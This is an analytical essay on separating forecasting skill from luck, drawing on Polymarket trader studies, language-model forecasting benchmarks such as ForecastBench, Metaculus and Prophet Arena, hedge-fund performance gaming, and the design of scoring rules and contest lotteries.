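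Skilled accounts did much better in the same check. About 44% of those that passed the test on one set of events also passed it on the other, compared with roughly 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. If 5% of unskilled accounts pass by luck, at least two-fifths of the accounts that passed the first time had a real advantage.

In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram wrote that about 3% of accounts "earn profits persistently". This overstates the finding. If 3% pass the test and 44% of those pass it again, the share that passes twice is closer to 1.4%.

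### What the test can miss

One reason to be careful even with the 44% is that the researchers divided the events at random, so both sets cover the same years. An account that bet heavily on one party in an election year would have related events in both sets. The researchers grouped bets within one event, but a presidential election, the Senate races and later cabinet appointments may count as different events. The estimate of back-test overfitting has the same weakness for such an account.

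Buyers of favorites can also pass the test without any skill. Suppose an account buys contracts at 95 cents on ten unrelated events, each with a true probability of 95%. Its expected profit is zero, but all ten contracts have a 60% chance of paying out. The account would then have ten small gains and no losses, a record that only one simulated history in 1,024 would match, so the test would count it as skilled. The test should pass 5% of unskilled accounts, but it would pass 60% of accounts like this one, and 60% of those would pass again on ten new events. When a favorite eventually fails, the account loses as much on that contract as it earned on nineteen successes.

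This problem follows from the procedure as Nechepurenko describes it. The Jerusalem Post says the researchers simulated random outcomes, which would avoid the problem if they drew them at the odds implied by market prices. Either way, many accounts trade like this. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, sorted 587 promising Polymarket accounts by the prices they paid and placed 252 of them in a group that typically made nearly half its purchases at 90 cents or more.

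The test can also miss people who know a great deal, because it needs many events to separate skill from luck. A single correct bet does not show whether the bettor had secret information or guessed. Gomez-Cram and colleagues therefore ran their main analysis on accounts that had traded in at least ten events. They looked separately at three accounts that had bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces seized him in January 2026, and the test classed all three as lucky. US prosecutors have since charged a soldier who helped to plan the operation with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket.

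### One election, thousands of bets

*Prediction Market Accuracy* treats different events as separate tests. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of traders in election markets, shows how misleading this can be. Among people with more than 100 trades, some had bet on both sides and others mostly on one. The one-sided traders paid prices that implied they would win 51.0% of their positions, but they won 59.6%. If all the positions were independent, the gap would be about 26 standard errors, which luck would practically never produce.

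But the one-sided traders had mostly bet on the winning side of one election. Thousands of positions depended on the same result, so they amount to one draw of luck. The paper concludes that we cannot tell these traders' success from luck. Their record is far larger than any benchmark would have, but it gives no more evidence of skill than the election gambler's. The traders who had bet on both sides won 50.7% of the time, slightly less than the 51.4% that their prices implied.

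Jia and Sun simulated traders whose true skill they knew. When they treated related events as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the traders they identified as skilled had no skill, compared with less than 1% when they accounted for the links between events.

### Do profitable traders stay profitable?

Selecting accounts by their results on earlier events and checking them on later ones is a better test than a random split. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) does this for Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines, such as a ceasefire by March, by June or by December. A trader's profit on these contracts comes partly from judging whether the event will happen at all and partly from judging when.

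The paper estimates that almost no account had true skill at judging whether events would happen. For timing, 7.8% of the 13,241 accounts with enough data made a statistically significant profit. Luck alone would produce about 5%, so the estimated share with true skill is only 1.4% to 3.8%. Among accounts that passed this test on the earlier half of the events, 22.5% passed it again on the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. Skill at timing therefore persists, but more than three-quarters of the accounts that first appeared skilled did not pass again.

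In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that traders' monthly performance is modestly persistent, but they warn that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. For example, people who lose all their money usually stop trading, and as we saw with mutual funds, leaving out the losers can make unskilled survivors look consistent.

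Jia and Sun found a different version of this problem. They followed 1,088 accounts they had already picked as promising and predicted whether each would make a profit the following week. Accounts that had just made a profit had 2.63 times the odds of making one again. For example, if 40% of the other accounts made a profit, about 64% of the previously profitable accounts would. Using the previous week's result also improved the predictions' Brier score by 7.5%, from 0.2493 to 0.2306.

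But an account that is idle one week is likely to be idle the next, and Jia and Sun count both weeks as unprofitable, so a model can score well by identifying accounts that have stopped trading. When they left out accounts with no profit or loss in the previous week, the improvement shrank to less than 1% (from 0.2480 to 0.2459). Adding the number of trades and the size of past gains and losses made the predictions slightly worse.

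The Polymarket results seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Gomez-Cram and colleagues looked for accounts that won consistently across many events, and found that many of them did so again. Akey and colleagues, like Jia and Sun, tested whether profit in one short period leads to profit in the next, and found little evidence that it does. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project, ranks based on many equally weighted forecasts were more stable over time than ranks based on money.

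### Making money without forecasting better

Even a lasting profit may not come from good forecasts. Suppose everyone on a market agrees that an event has a 50% chance. A trader who offers to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51 will earn two cents whenever both offers find a taker. These profits come from people in a hurry to trade, and they can continue for years even though the trader's forecasts are no better than anyone else's.

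Akey and colleagues found this pattern on Polymarket. Successful traders tend to post limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones use market orders, which take the best price available. In *Whether Is Not When*, accounts with significant timing profits had also posted the order in 62% of their trading volume, compared with 36% for other accounts. The paper found that their trades added nothing to the accuracy of current prices. Della Vedova likewise finds that profit in prediction markets is more closely tied to how well people execute their trades than to their accuracy.

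Traders who made the most money must have bought contracts that paid out more than they cost, whether or not they knew anything. If a million people bet on coin tosses at fair odds, the top 2% will also show a large gap between payout and price. The trade publication InGame reported such a gap in the study by Akey and colleagues, where contracts bought by the top 2% of traders paid out 8 to 15 cents more than their price and those bought by the worst traders paid out about 15 cents less. InGame concluded that the winners were not simply lucky, but the figures would be evidence of skill only if they came from trades made after the traders were ranked.

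The concentration of profits is weak evidence of skill for the same reason. Akey and colleagues report that 1% of the profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Some people bet $10 and others bet $1 million, so a few large accounts would take most of the gains even if every outcome were due to luck.

In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, successful traders were also good forecasters when they switched to giving probabilities. Those markets ranked people who had all started with $10,000 in play money, which left less room for professional traders and large fortunes to shape the results. Profit may be a fair guide to forecasting ability in such markets but a poor one on Polymarket.

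If the best accounts do have an edge, others might profit by copying them. Jia and Sun tried this in October 2026 with a program that watched promising accounts and placed small orders within five minutes of their trades. In a simulation using real market prices, 283 purchases earned about $44, but 20 purchases with real money lost about $3. Thirteen of those 20 cost more than the original trader had paid. The original trade may use up the cheapest offers before the copier's order arrives, though new offers can quickly replace them.

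A single bet on the cryptocurrency ether had earned the simulated account $56, and without that bet the account would have lost about $12. A data check had blocked the program from making the same bet with real money.

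## Language models ranked on short forecasting and trading tests

The Polymarket researchers could follow the same accounts for years, but developers replace language models so quickly that rankings have to rely on a few months of results. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues could not tell whether any model behaved like the election gambler. The live rankings since then contain no clear case of this, but they do show models that are overconfident when they disagree with a market, and top models whose scores are too close to tell apart.

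### Why the window is short

A language model may remember how past events turned out, so a clean back-test can use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues found that the window for such questions is narrowing, because developers now train on data from closer to the release date and release successors sooner. A narrower window holds fewer questions, which makes scores noisier, and those questions all have short horizons.

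*Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, puts the usable window for backtests at a few months, because testing on events from a year ago would require an older, weaker model. FutureSearch also has to stop its forecasters from finding the answers online, so for each question it saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages while the outcome is still unknown, and the forecasters can later search only those pages.

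The start of the window is uncertain too. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. A buffer of a few months would be safer, but it could use up most of the window.

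In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked eight models on financial questions, such as future share prices and company results. They deliberately chose older models so that all eight could be tested on events that resolved in the same window after July 2025. Testing newer models would have required a later window and a wait for its events to resolve.

Liu and colleagues also tested how far a back-test can be trusted. Three of the models did better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones in 25 of 27 comparisons, which suggests that they had memorized some outcomes. For events after the cutoffs, the researchers compared back-tests with live forecasts over matched one-week windows. With ordinary web search, the two differed by 0.12 on average. The gap shrank to 0.03 when they blocked pages published after the forecast date and had another model screen the rest. The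 0.12 gap is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 22 systems they ranked (0.71 and 0.56), and the 0.03 gap is six times the difference between the top two.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes an early claim that a model had beaten human forecasters. In a back-test on 177 questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 10 points, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores could be as large as 0.0075, about four times the observed gap. The lead also depended on a statistical rescaling that the researchers applied only to the model's forecasts, and a later informal check on other questions did not reproduce it. This looks like mean reversion, but web pages containing the answers may have caused part of the early success.

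### ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, so models cannot answer from memory. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and counts of armed clashes.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. On the benchmark as a whole, the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and either Cassi's system (*p* = 0.41) or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). It described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

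*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the same leaderboard a month later. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's, so a score below zero means that the forecaster beat the price. Cassi scored −0.022 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006) and the superforecasters scored −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002). The 0.005 gap between them is less than a third of the margin of error on either score.

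Dominus then tested whether anyone could beat the price they had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters would each be significantly better than the price if tested alone, and Dominus argues that testing them this way is fair because other people had already named them. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

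A superforecaster made a similar point in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, so "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services and has an interest in the outcome, but the superforecaster is describing an ordinary selection effect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for question difficulty.

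The superforecasters' published score on the leaderboard's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their record against the market had not changed. The published score also depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which had risen by 37%, so the drop was not regression to the mean, although it looked like it.

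Below the very top, the rankings look stable. New entries join the main leaderboard after 50 days. By then, according to Dominus's summary of the institute's own analysis, rank correlations on market questions have leveled off at 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter stay there, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If the later rankings still count the earlier questions, that overlap may explain some of the agreement.

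The institute also publishes a preliminary ranking once 225 of an entry's data questions have resolved, which takes about ten days. It calls these early results robust, and in July it listed 17 entries above the superforecasters. But many data questions are about whether a share price or an interest rate will rise, so one good or bad week in the markets can settle many of them at once.

### Metaculus's tournaments for bots

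The forecasting platform Metaculus has run repeated tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the platform ranked them by total peer score, which rewards a forecast for being better than the other entrants' forecasts. These are some of the results:

| Place | Bot | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
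| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

Even the first- and tenth-ranked bots have overlapping intervals. If the top two bots' errors were unrelated, it would take about 26,000 questions, or 87 tournaments of this size, to show that a gap of 0.6 was more than luck. Bots that answer the same questions tend to have related errors, so the number needed is probably smaller, but still too large for a developer to wait for.

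Ranking by total score keeps a bot from winning on a lucky average over a few questions. Two other bots had averages high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 questions.

The entrants keep changing, so it is hard to say whether the leaders of one season lead the next. The best evidence comes from Metaculus's own bots, which give different language models almost the same simple prompt. Their best finishes in five earlier tournaments were fourth, sixth, first, second and tenth, but in spring 2026 none made the top ten and only one made the top 20.

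Earlier good luck probably doesn't explain this decline. The bot that came second in the second quarter of 2025 ran on OpenAI's o3. In spring 2026, a Metaculus bot using o3 still came fourth among the platform's own 65 bots, ahead of several with newer models. It had fallen behind mainly outside developers' bots, which used more elaborate methods to research and combine forecasts.

The fall also suggests that the ranking reflects more than luck. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 entrants in the full tournament, and none of them reached the top ten. If places were random, the chance of that would be about 1%. But these bots share a prompt and often a news source, so their luck is partly shared, and the evidence is weaker than it would be if their results were independent.

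The steadiest result is that Metaculus's professional human forecasters beat individual bots. On 99 questions both groups answered, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. A team of the best bots came much closer, trailing the professional team by 1.25 points, with an interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but some of the bots' wins were large, so the near-tie depends heavily on a few answers.

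### Accuracy and profit on Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena collects AI forecasts on real prediction-market contracts, along with the market prices at the time. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) used these data in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* to study why models with good scores often lose money.

They proved that one way of sizing bets has a positive expected profit whenever a forecaster is more accurate than the market, provided that trading barely moves the price. Under the Brier score, the trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast *p* and the price *q*. If the true probability is *r* and the trader buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, the expected profit is

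2(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *q*) = [(*q* − *r*)² − (*p* − *r*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy, and (*p* − *q*)² is a bonus for disagreeing with the market. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, so the accuracy part is −0.08, but the bonus is 0.16, which makes the expected profit 0.08. A forecaster who correctly said 60% would buy a quarter as many contracts and have an expected profit of only 0.02.

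Profit therefore depends on the forecast being on the same side of the price as the true probability, and overconfidence makes the bets larger. If the true probability had been 40%, the overconfident forecaster would have lost four times as much as one who said 60%.

Gu and colleagues simulated this strategy for 18 models, with between about 600 and 3,900 events for each. These are some of the returns, in dollars per $100 staked:

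| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 27 to 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 17 to 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | 14 to 41 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 2 to 33 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 | −3 to 17 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt D | −23.8 | +23.6 | −0.2 | −5 to 4 |

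The top three were more accurate than the market and made money, but their intervals overlap so much that their order could easily change. With prompt B, GPT-5.5 was probably less accurate than the market but still made a profit. Changing only the prompt moved its return by 17 points, more than the gap between first and third place. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed the trades would not move them, so actual returns would have been lower.

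A model can have a high forecasting score and still lose money betting. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.916 out of 1 on 11,789 markets at its high reasoning setting, about 0.04 less than repeating the market price would have scored. Gu and colleagues tried three betting rules, and the model did best with the one based on the log score, but it still lost 7.8%. At its basic setting, it also scored 0.916 and lost 4.4%. The standard errors of the two returns are 3.6 and 3.9 points, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

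Many of the 11,789 markets depend on the same event, such as whether the price of bitcoin will pass each of several thresholds, which makes the average score less precise than it would be if they were independent. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.916 have a standard deviation of at most 0.28, so the standard error for 11,789 independent markets would be at most 0.0026. The reported standard error is 0.006, so the markets were equivalent to at most about 2,100 independent ones. Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored within 0.005 of GPT-5.2, which is less than one standard error.

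### Live trading records

Gu and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 3 model $200 to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 26 days in April and May 2026. It traded in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

Gu and colleagues report an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. That interval looks too narrow, because an annual ratio measured over 26 days has a standard error of about 3.7. The *t*-statistic is therefore only about 0.9, and at the same ratio the trial would have needed more than four months to reach the usual threshold of 2. They say they only wanted to test whether the strategy could survive real fees and thin markets, which it did. They don't claim that the month proved any trading skill.

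FutureSearch has a longer record. In August 2025 its forecasters predicted the revenue, profit margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. FutureSearch then tracked an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares its forecasts suggested were cheapest and bet against the most expensive. By May 2026 the portfolio had gained 26.6%, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. Over about nine months, that gives a *t*-statistic of 2.7, which is good evidence for a single strategy chosen in advance. But the result covers only one period, and FutureSearch would have had less reason to publish a disappointing result.

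### When the gaps are as small as the noise

In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) compared 11 forecasting models, none of them language models, on the daily returns of five large US shares, and worked out how far their ranking could be trusted. Six of the models had learned from large collections of many kinds of time series, and the researchers trained the other five separately on each share's history.

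The test covered ten windows of 20 trading days between August 2024 and February 2026. Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank, 2.9, just ahead of TimesFM-2.5 at 3.1. But with about 200 days of data, the margin of error on an average was roughly as large as the differences between the top models. Halving that margin would take about 800 trading days, or more than three years.

The six general models won eight of the ten tasks. These tasks are weaker evidence of a stable result than ten separate tests would be, because they covered only five shares, each measured in two nearly identical ways. For four of the five shares, the same model won both times. The six models did better than predicting a return of zero every day in only 16 of 60 cases, and only two of those improvements were statistically significant.

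The ranking by Liu and colleagues was steadier across research programs. They ran six of their models with three different programs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came first and DeepSeek V4 Flash second with all three. All three comparisons used the same events, so the agreement could still reflect luck with those events. Gemini led in the United States and Hong Kong and came second in China, where DeepSeek narrowly led. DeepSeek made the top three in the other two markets. A good result in one market was therefore some guide to results in the others.

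### Overconfidence, gambling and shared errors

The Prophet Arena data show most clearly how models go wrong. Gu and colleagues compared each model's forecasts with market prices and checked how often its bets won. Forecasts from GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others were within 15 points of the price about 80% of the time. As their forecasts moved further from the price, their share of winning bets fell from over half to below 30%. Bets on cheap contracts can win 30% of the time and still make money, but as a group these models lost 8.6%.

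A large disagreement with a well-informed market more often reflects error than special knowledge, so such forecasts need shrinking towards the price, much as an extreme trading record does towards the group average. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 15 points of the price about nine times in ten. Their bets won about equally often at every distance from the price. Gemini 3 earned 14% and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 18%, each about two standard errors above zero.

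Calibration would not have exposed the overconfident models. GPT-5.2's average calibration error was only about two percentage points, because most of its forecasts were close to the market price. A trader who sized bets by the Kelly rule, which treats the forecast as the true probability, would have discovered the overconfidence quickly and, with many of the models, lost everything.

Overconfidence of this kind can put a model at the top of a short ranking by luck, but it differs from the election gambler's strategy. The gambler answers every question consistently with one assumption, whereas an overconfident model may be too sure of a rate cut on one question and of a football result on the next. Unlike the gambler's errors, the model's partly cancel out over many questions. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether a model's departures from market prices all fit the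 same scenario. A model with a strong political leaning could make the gambler's bet even if nobody planned it.

Some developers reduce variance by combining the forecasts of several language models, which cancels errors that the models do not share. The best open-source bot in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament took the median of several models' forecasts and included Grok because its errors were less like the others'. The top bot alone scored 4.5 points below the team of professionals, while medians of the best two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Using all 173 bots was clearly worse, since most of the added bots were weaker forecasters.

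Errors that the models do share are harder to remove, and market prices are one source of them. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before each forecast is due. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 out of 100 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Several high-ranking anonymous entries were within half a percentage point of the price on more than 40% of questions, and one was that close on 67%. This doesn't prove that they copied the price, because some entrants may have looked up a newer one or reached a similar answer on their own.

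Entries that stay close to the market price have the same errors, so their ranking depends on the few questions where they depart from it. If the market got one event badly wrong, most of the AI entries could fall together, and a human team that had expected the event would gain on nearly all of them.

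## Scoring rules and contest designs that reward skill over variance

A contest organizer can't remove the luck from an election, but can choose which questions to ask, when to ask them, how to score the answers and how to award the prize.

### More questions

A longer list of questions helps only as far as the luck on each question is separate. Suppose two forecasters answer *n* questions, and the gaps between their scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The average gap is then as noisy as an average over this many independent questions:

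effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is about 17. However long the list gets, the number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 100 questions | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 83 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Very small correlations between markets matter when there are many markets. The 11,789 Prophet Arena markets were equivalent to at most about 2,100 independent ones, and an average correlation of 0.0004 would be enough to cause that.

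Spreading questions across topics helps more than adding questions on the same topic. If 100 questions all concern one topic and have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as five independent questions. If they are split evenly across ten unrelated topics, with the same correlation within each topic, they provide as much as about 36. Paleka and colleagues suggest generating larger sets of synthetic questions, but they add that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost every question worth asking.

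The formula gives the size of the noise but not its shape. In the hidden-coin contest, the correlation between tosses is 1/9, so 100 tosses give about as much information as eight independent ones. If the noise were normally distributed, the gambler would beat the honest forecaster about 31% of the time. The true figure is 48%, because the result depends mainly on one coin and is either clearly good or clearly bad.

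Adding questions to a contest also doesn't make forecasters report their true beliefs. Monroe and colleagues showed that a forecaster with a large lead gains by hedging, no matter how long the contest is.

### Several windows with different forecast dates

In the hidden-coin contest, a second window gives the gambler another coin to guess. A gambler who reports a two-thirds chance for the guessed side in each window beats the honest forecaster overall if more than 58.5% of all tosses match the guesses. About 67% match in a window where the guess was right and 33% where it was wrong. Over many tosses, the gambler therefore needs to guess right in more than three-quarters of the windows.

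| Windows | Gambler's chance, many questions in each | Gambler's chance, 100 questions in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 48% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 18% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 19% |
| 5 | 3/16 | 15% |
| 10 | about 1/18 | 6% |

The chance halves with each added window up to four, then jumps at five, because four right guesses out of five are just enough, while three out of four fall just short. With only 100 questions in each window, luck on individual tosses makes these changes less sharp, and the third and fourth windows add little.

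These figures assume that the forecast dates change as well as the resolution dates. Otherwise one hidden coin would decide every window.

A cautious gambler, who reports 55% instead of two-thirds, is harder to catch. This gambler needs to guess right in only about 58% of the windows, so over three windows with many questions, two right guesses are enough to beat the honest forecaster, which happens about half the time. But the average loss from gambling is only about a twelfth as large, so an organizer who picks this forecaster by mistake gives up much less accuracy.

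The number of gamblers also matters, because the odds in the table apply to one gambler named in advance. If 100 gamblers guess at random, about a dozen will be right in all three windows, and one of those will probably come first. It takes seven windows for the expected number of perfect records to fall below one. If the hidden factor is a US presidential election, seven windows take 28 years.

Conditional questions are a quicker way to deal with a factor the organizer can foresee. In the student loan example, the contest could ask for the probability that collection resumes if the Republican wins and, separately, if the Democrat wins. Only the forecast for the actual winner would count. The honest forecaster and the gambler would both give a 90% chance that collection resumes if the Republican wins, and neither would gain anything by backing a candidate. The method fails when nobody foresees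 the factor, as in 2019, when hardly anyone would have thought to ask for forecasts conditional on a pandemic.

### Dividing a forecaster's score by its volatility

Paleka and colleagues also recommend borrowing risk adjustment from finance. A Sharpe ratio for forecasters might divide the average improvement in Brier score over a benchmark, such as the market price, by the standard deviation of that improvement. However, this ratio would reward forecasters for reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe.

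Suppose the market gives an event a probability *b* and a forecaster believes it is *p*, which is higher. If the forecaster reports *q*, somewhere above *b*, the expected improvement is (*q* − *b*)(2*p* − *b* − *q*) and its standard deviation is 2(*q* − *b*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The ratio is therefore

(2*p* − *b* − *q*) / (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

This ratio grows as *q* falls towards *b*. If the market probability is 50% and the forecaster believes 60%, reporting 51% instead of an honest 60% nearly doubles the ratio per question, from 0.10 to 0.19, but cuts the forecast's expected improvement on the market by four-fifths. An investor can scale up a small, steady bet by borrowing, but nobody can scale up a forecast of 51% without knowing that the forecaster believed 60%.

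The measure also doesn't account for the hidden coin. A gambler who guessed right and then answered 500 tosses would have a *t*-statistic of about 3.9 against the honest forecaster. Only the volatility between windows would reveal the risk, which takes many windows to estimate. M6 showed that teams can gamble for rank even under a risk-adjusted score.

### Managers who hide rare losses

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) found in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that fund managers can use options to game the Sharpe ratio. One way is to give up large gains, because the ratio treats an unusually good year as risk. Suppose a fund beats the risk-free rate by 5 percentage points in each of four years and by 30 in the fifth. Its average excess return is 10%, its volatility is 10% and its Sharpe ratio is 1. If the manager had given up any excess return above 10% in the fifth year and received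 nothing in return, the ratio would have been 3.

Another way is to take on a small risk of disaster. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how far a manager with no skill can take this. Suppose the manager wants to beat the risk-free rate by 10% this year with a fund of $100:

1. The manager sells 110 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the stock market falls below a set level by a set day.
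2. The manager picks a level at which each option sells for about 9 cents, which raises $10.
3. If the market stays above the level, the fund keeps the whole $110.
4. If the market falls below it, the fund pays out the $110 and has nothing left. The chance of this is at most about 9%.

The manager adds no value on average, but with a chance of at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, the fund beats the risk-free rate by exactly 10% every year for ten years. Its excess return does not vary until the crash, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite up to then. The manager can imitate a skilled rival's 10% return without knowing how the rival earns it.

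Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of any excess return. On a $100 million fund with a risk-free rate of 5%, Foster and Young calculate that the unskilled manager would expect to collect more than $40 million over ten years, against more than $80 million for a manager who really could earn the extra 10%. They then tested the usual reforms:

- Some funds pay the bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. The mimic's fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes, so this changes nothing.
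- Paying the bonus only after ten years still leaves an expected bonus of $43.3 million, because the fund's rapid growth makes up for the chance of a crash.
- If managers must invest their own money in the fund, the unskilled manager's expected wealth falls no further relative to the skilled one's than it would have without the rule.
- A penalty for losses works only if managers set money aside to pay it. A skilled manager could have invested that money at a profit, so the contract has to pay enough to make up for this, and that is also enough to attract the mimic. Any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk keeps out the skilled ones too.

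The argument assumes that managers care only about expected income. A manager who fears ruin may not want to run the scheme, although Foster and Young point out that starting several funds with independent bets would spread the risk. They also note that it makes little difference to investors whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely mistaken.

Foster and Young (2010) concluded in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Investors also need to see the managers' positions.

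Forecasters can try something similar. Suppose 30 unrelated events each have a 2% chance, and one forecaster reports 0% for all of them. There is a 55% chance that none of them happens, and then this forecaster beats an honest one who reported 2% for each. But forecasters have to state their probabilities in advance, so anyone can see the zeros before the first event happens, whereas a hedge fund's investors may see only its returns.

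### A performance measure that managers cannot game

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002), Goetzmann and colleagues looked for a measure that no manager without information could expect to improve. Their answer looks like the average satisfaction of an investor who dislikes risk:

Θ = [1 / ((1 − *A*)Δ*t*)] × ln{ (1/*T*) Σ [(1 + *r*ₜ) / (1 + *r*_f)]^(1 − *A*) }

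*r*ₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, *r*_f is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods, Δ*t* is the length of each period in years, and *A* sets how strongly the measure penalizes risk. When returns are roughly normal, the measure is close to the average excess return minus *A*/2 times the variance. With *A* = 3, the penalty is about 6 points a year for a fund with 20% volatility and about 0.4 for one with 5% volatility.

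The measure resembles a proper scoring rule. Both apply a fixed curve to the result of each period or question and average the values, without dividing by the record's volatility. A big loss lowers the average more than an equal gain raises it, so an uninformed gamble lowers the expected result. When *A* is 1, the measure is the fund's average growth rate above the risk-free rate. For a bettor who follows the Kelly rule, this rate equals the bettor's log score minus the bookmaker's.

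However, the protection holds only on average, and luck still affects the scores. In the example of 100 strategies, the best volatile strategy returned about 45% in its first year and the best steady one about 13%. With *A* = 3 they would score about 39% and 12.6%, so the volatile strategy would still come first. A fund that sells disaster insurance also scores very well until the disaster. Its score then falls to minus infinity and stays there, unlike its Sharpe ratio.

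Scoring rules can penalize accurate forecasts when organizers record outcomes wrongly. If organizers get 2% of outcomes wrong, an impossible event will appear to have happened one time in fifty, and a forecaster who gave it 0% will then lose infinitely many points under the log score. Paleka and colleagues showed that, at this error rate and with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, forecasters could improve their expected log scores by never reporting below 3.8% or above 96.2%. Error rates of this size are realistic. They cite 1–5% for one set of questions that a search tool resolved automatically.

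### Awarding the prize by lottery

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty the strictly best choice if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Witkowski and colleagues therefore add a lottery, which they call ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. For one event it works like this:

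1. Every forecaster starts with an equal chance of the prize, 1/*n*.
2. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster gets a score of 1 minus their Brier score.
3. Each forecaster's chance changes by 1/*n* times the gap between their own score and the average score of the others.
4. The organizer draws the winner at random using these chances, which always add up to 1.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and three forecasters report 60%, 90% and 20%:

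| Report | Lottery chance if it happens | Lottery chance if it does not | Average lottery chance | Chance if the best score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 39% | 36% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 46% | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| 20% | 15% | 52% | 29.5% | 40% |

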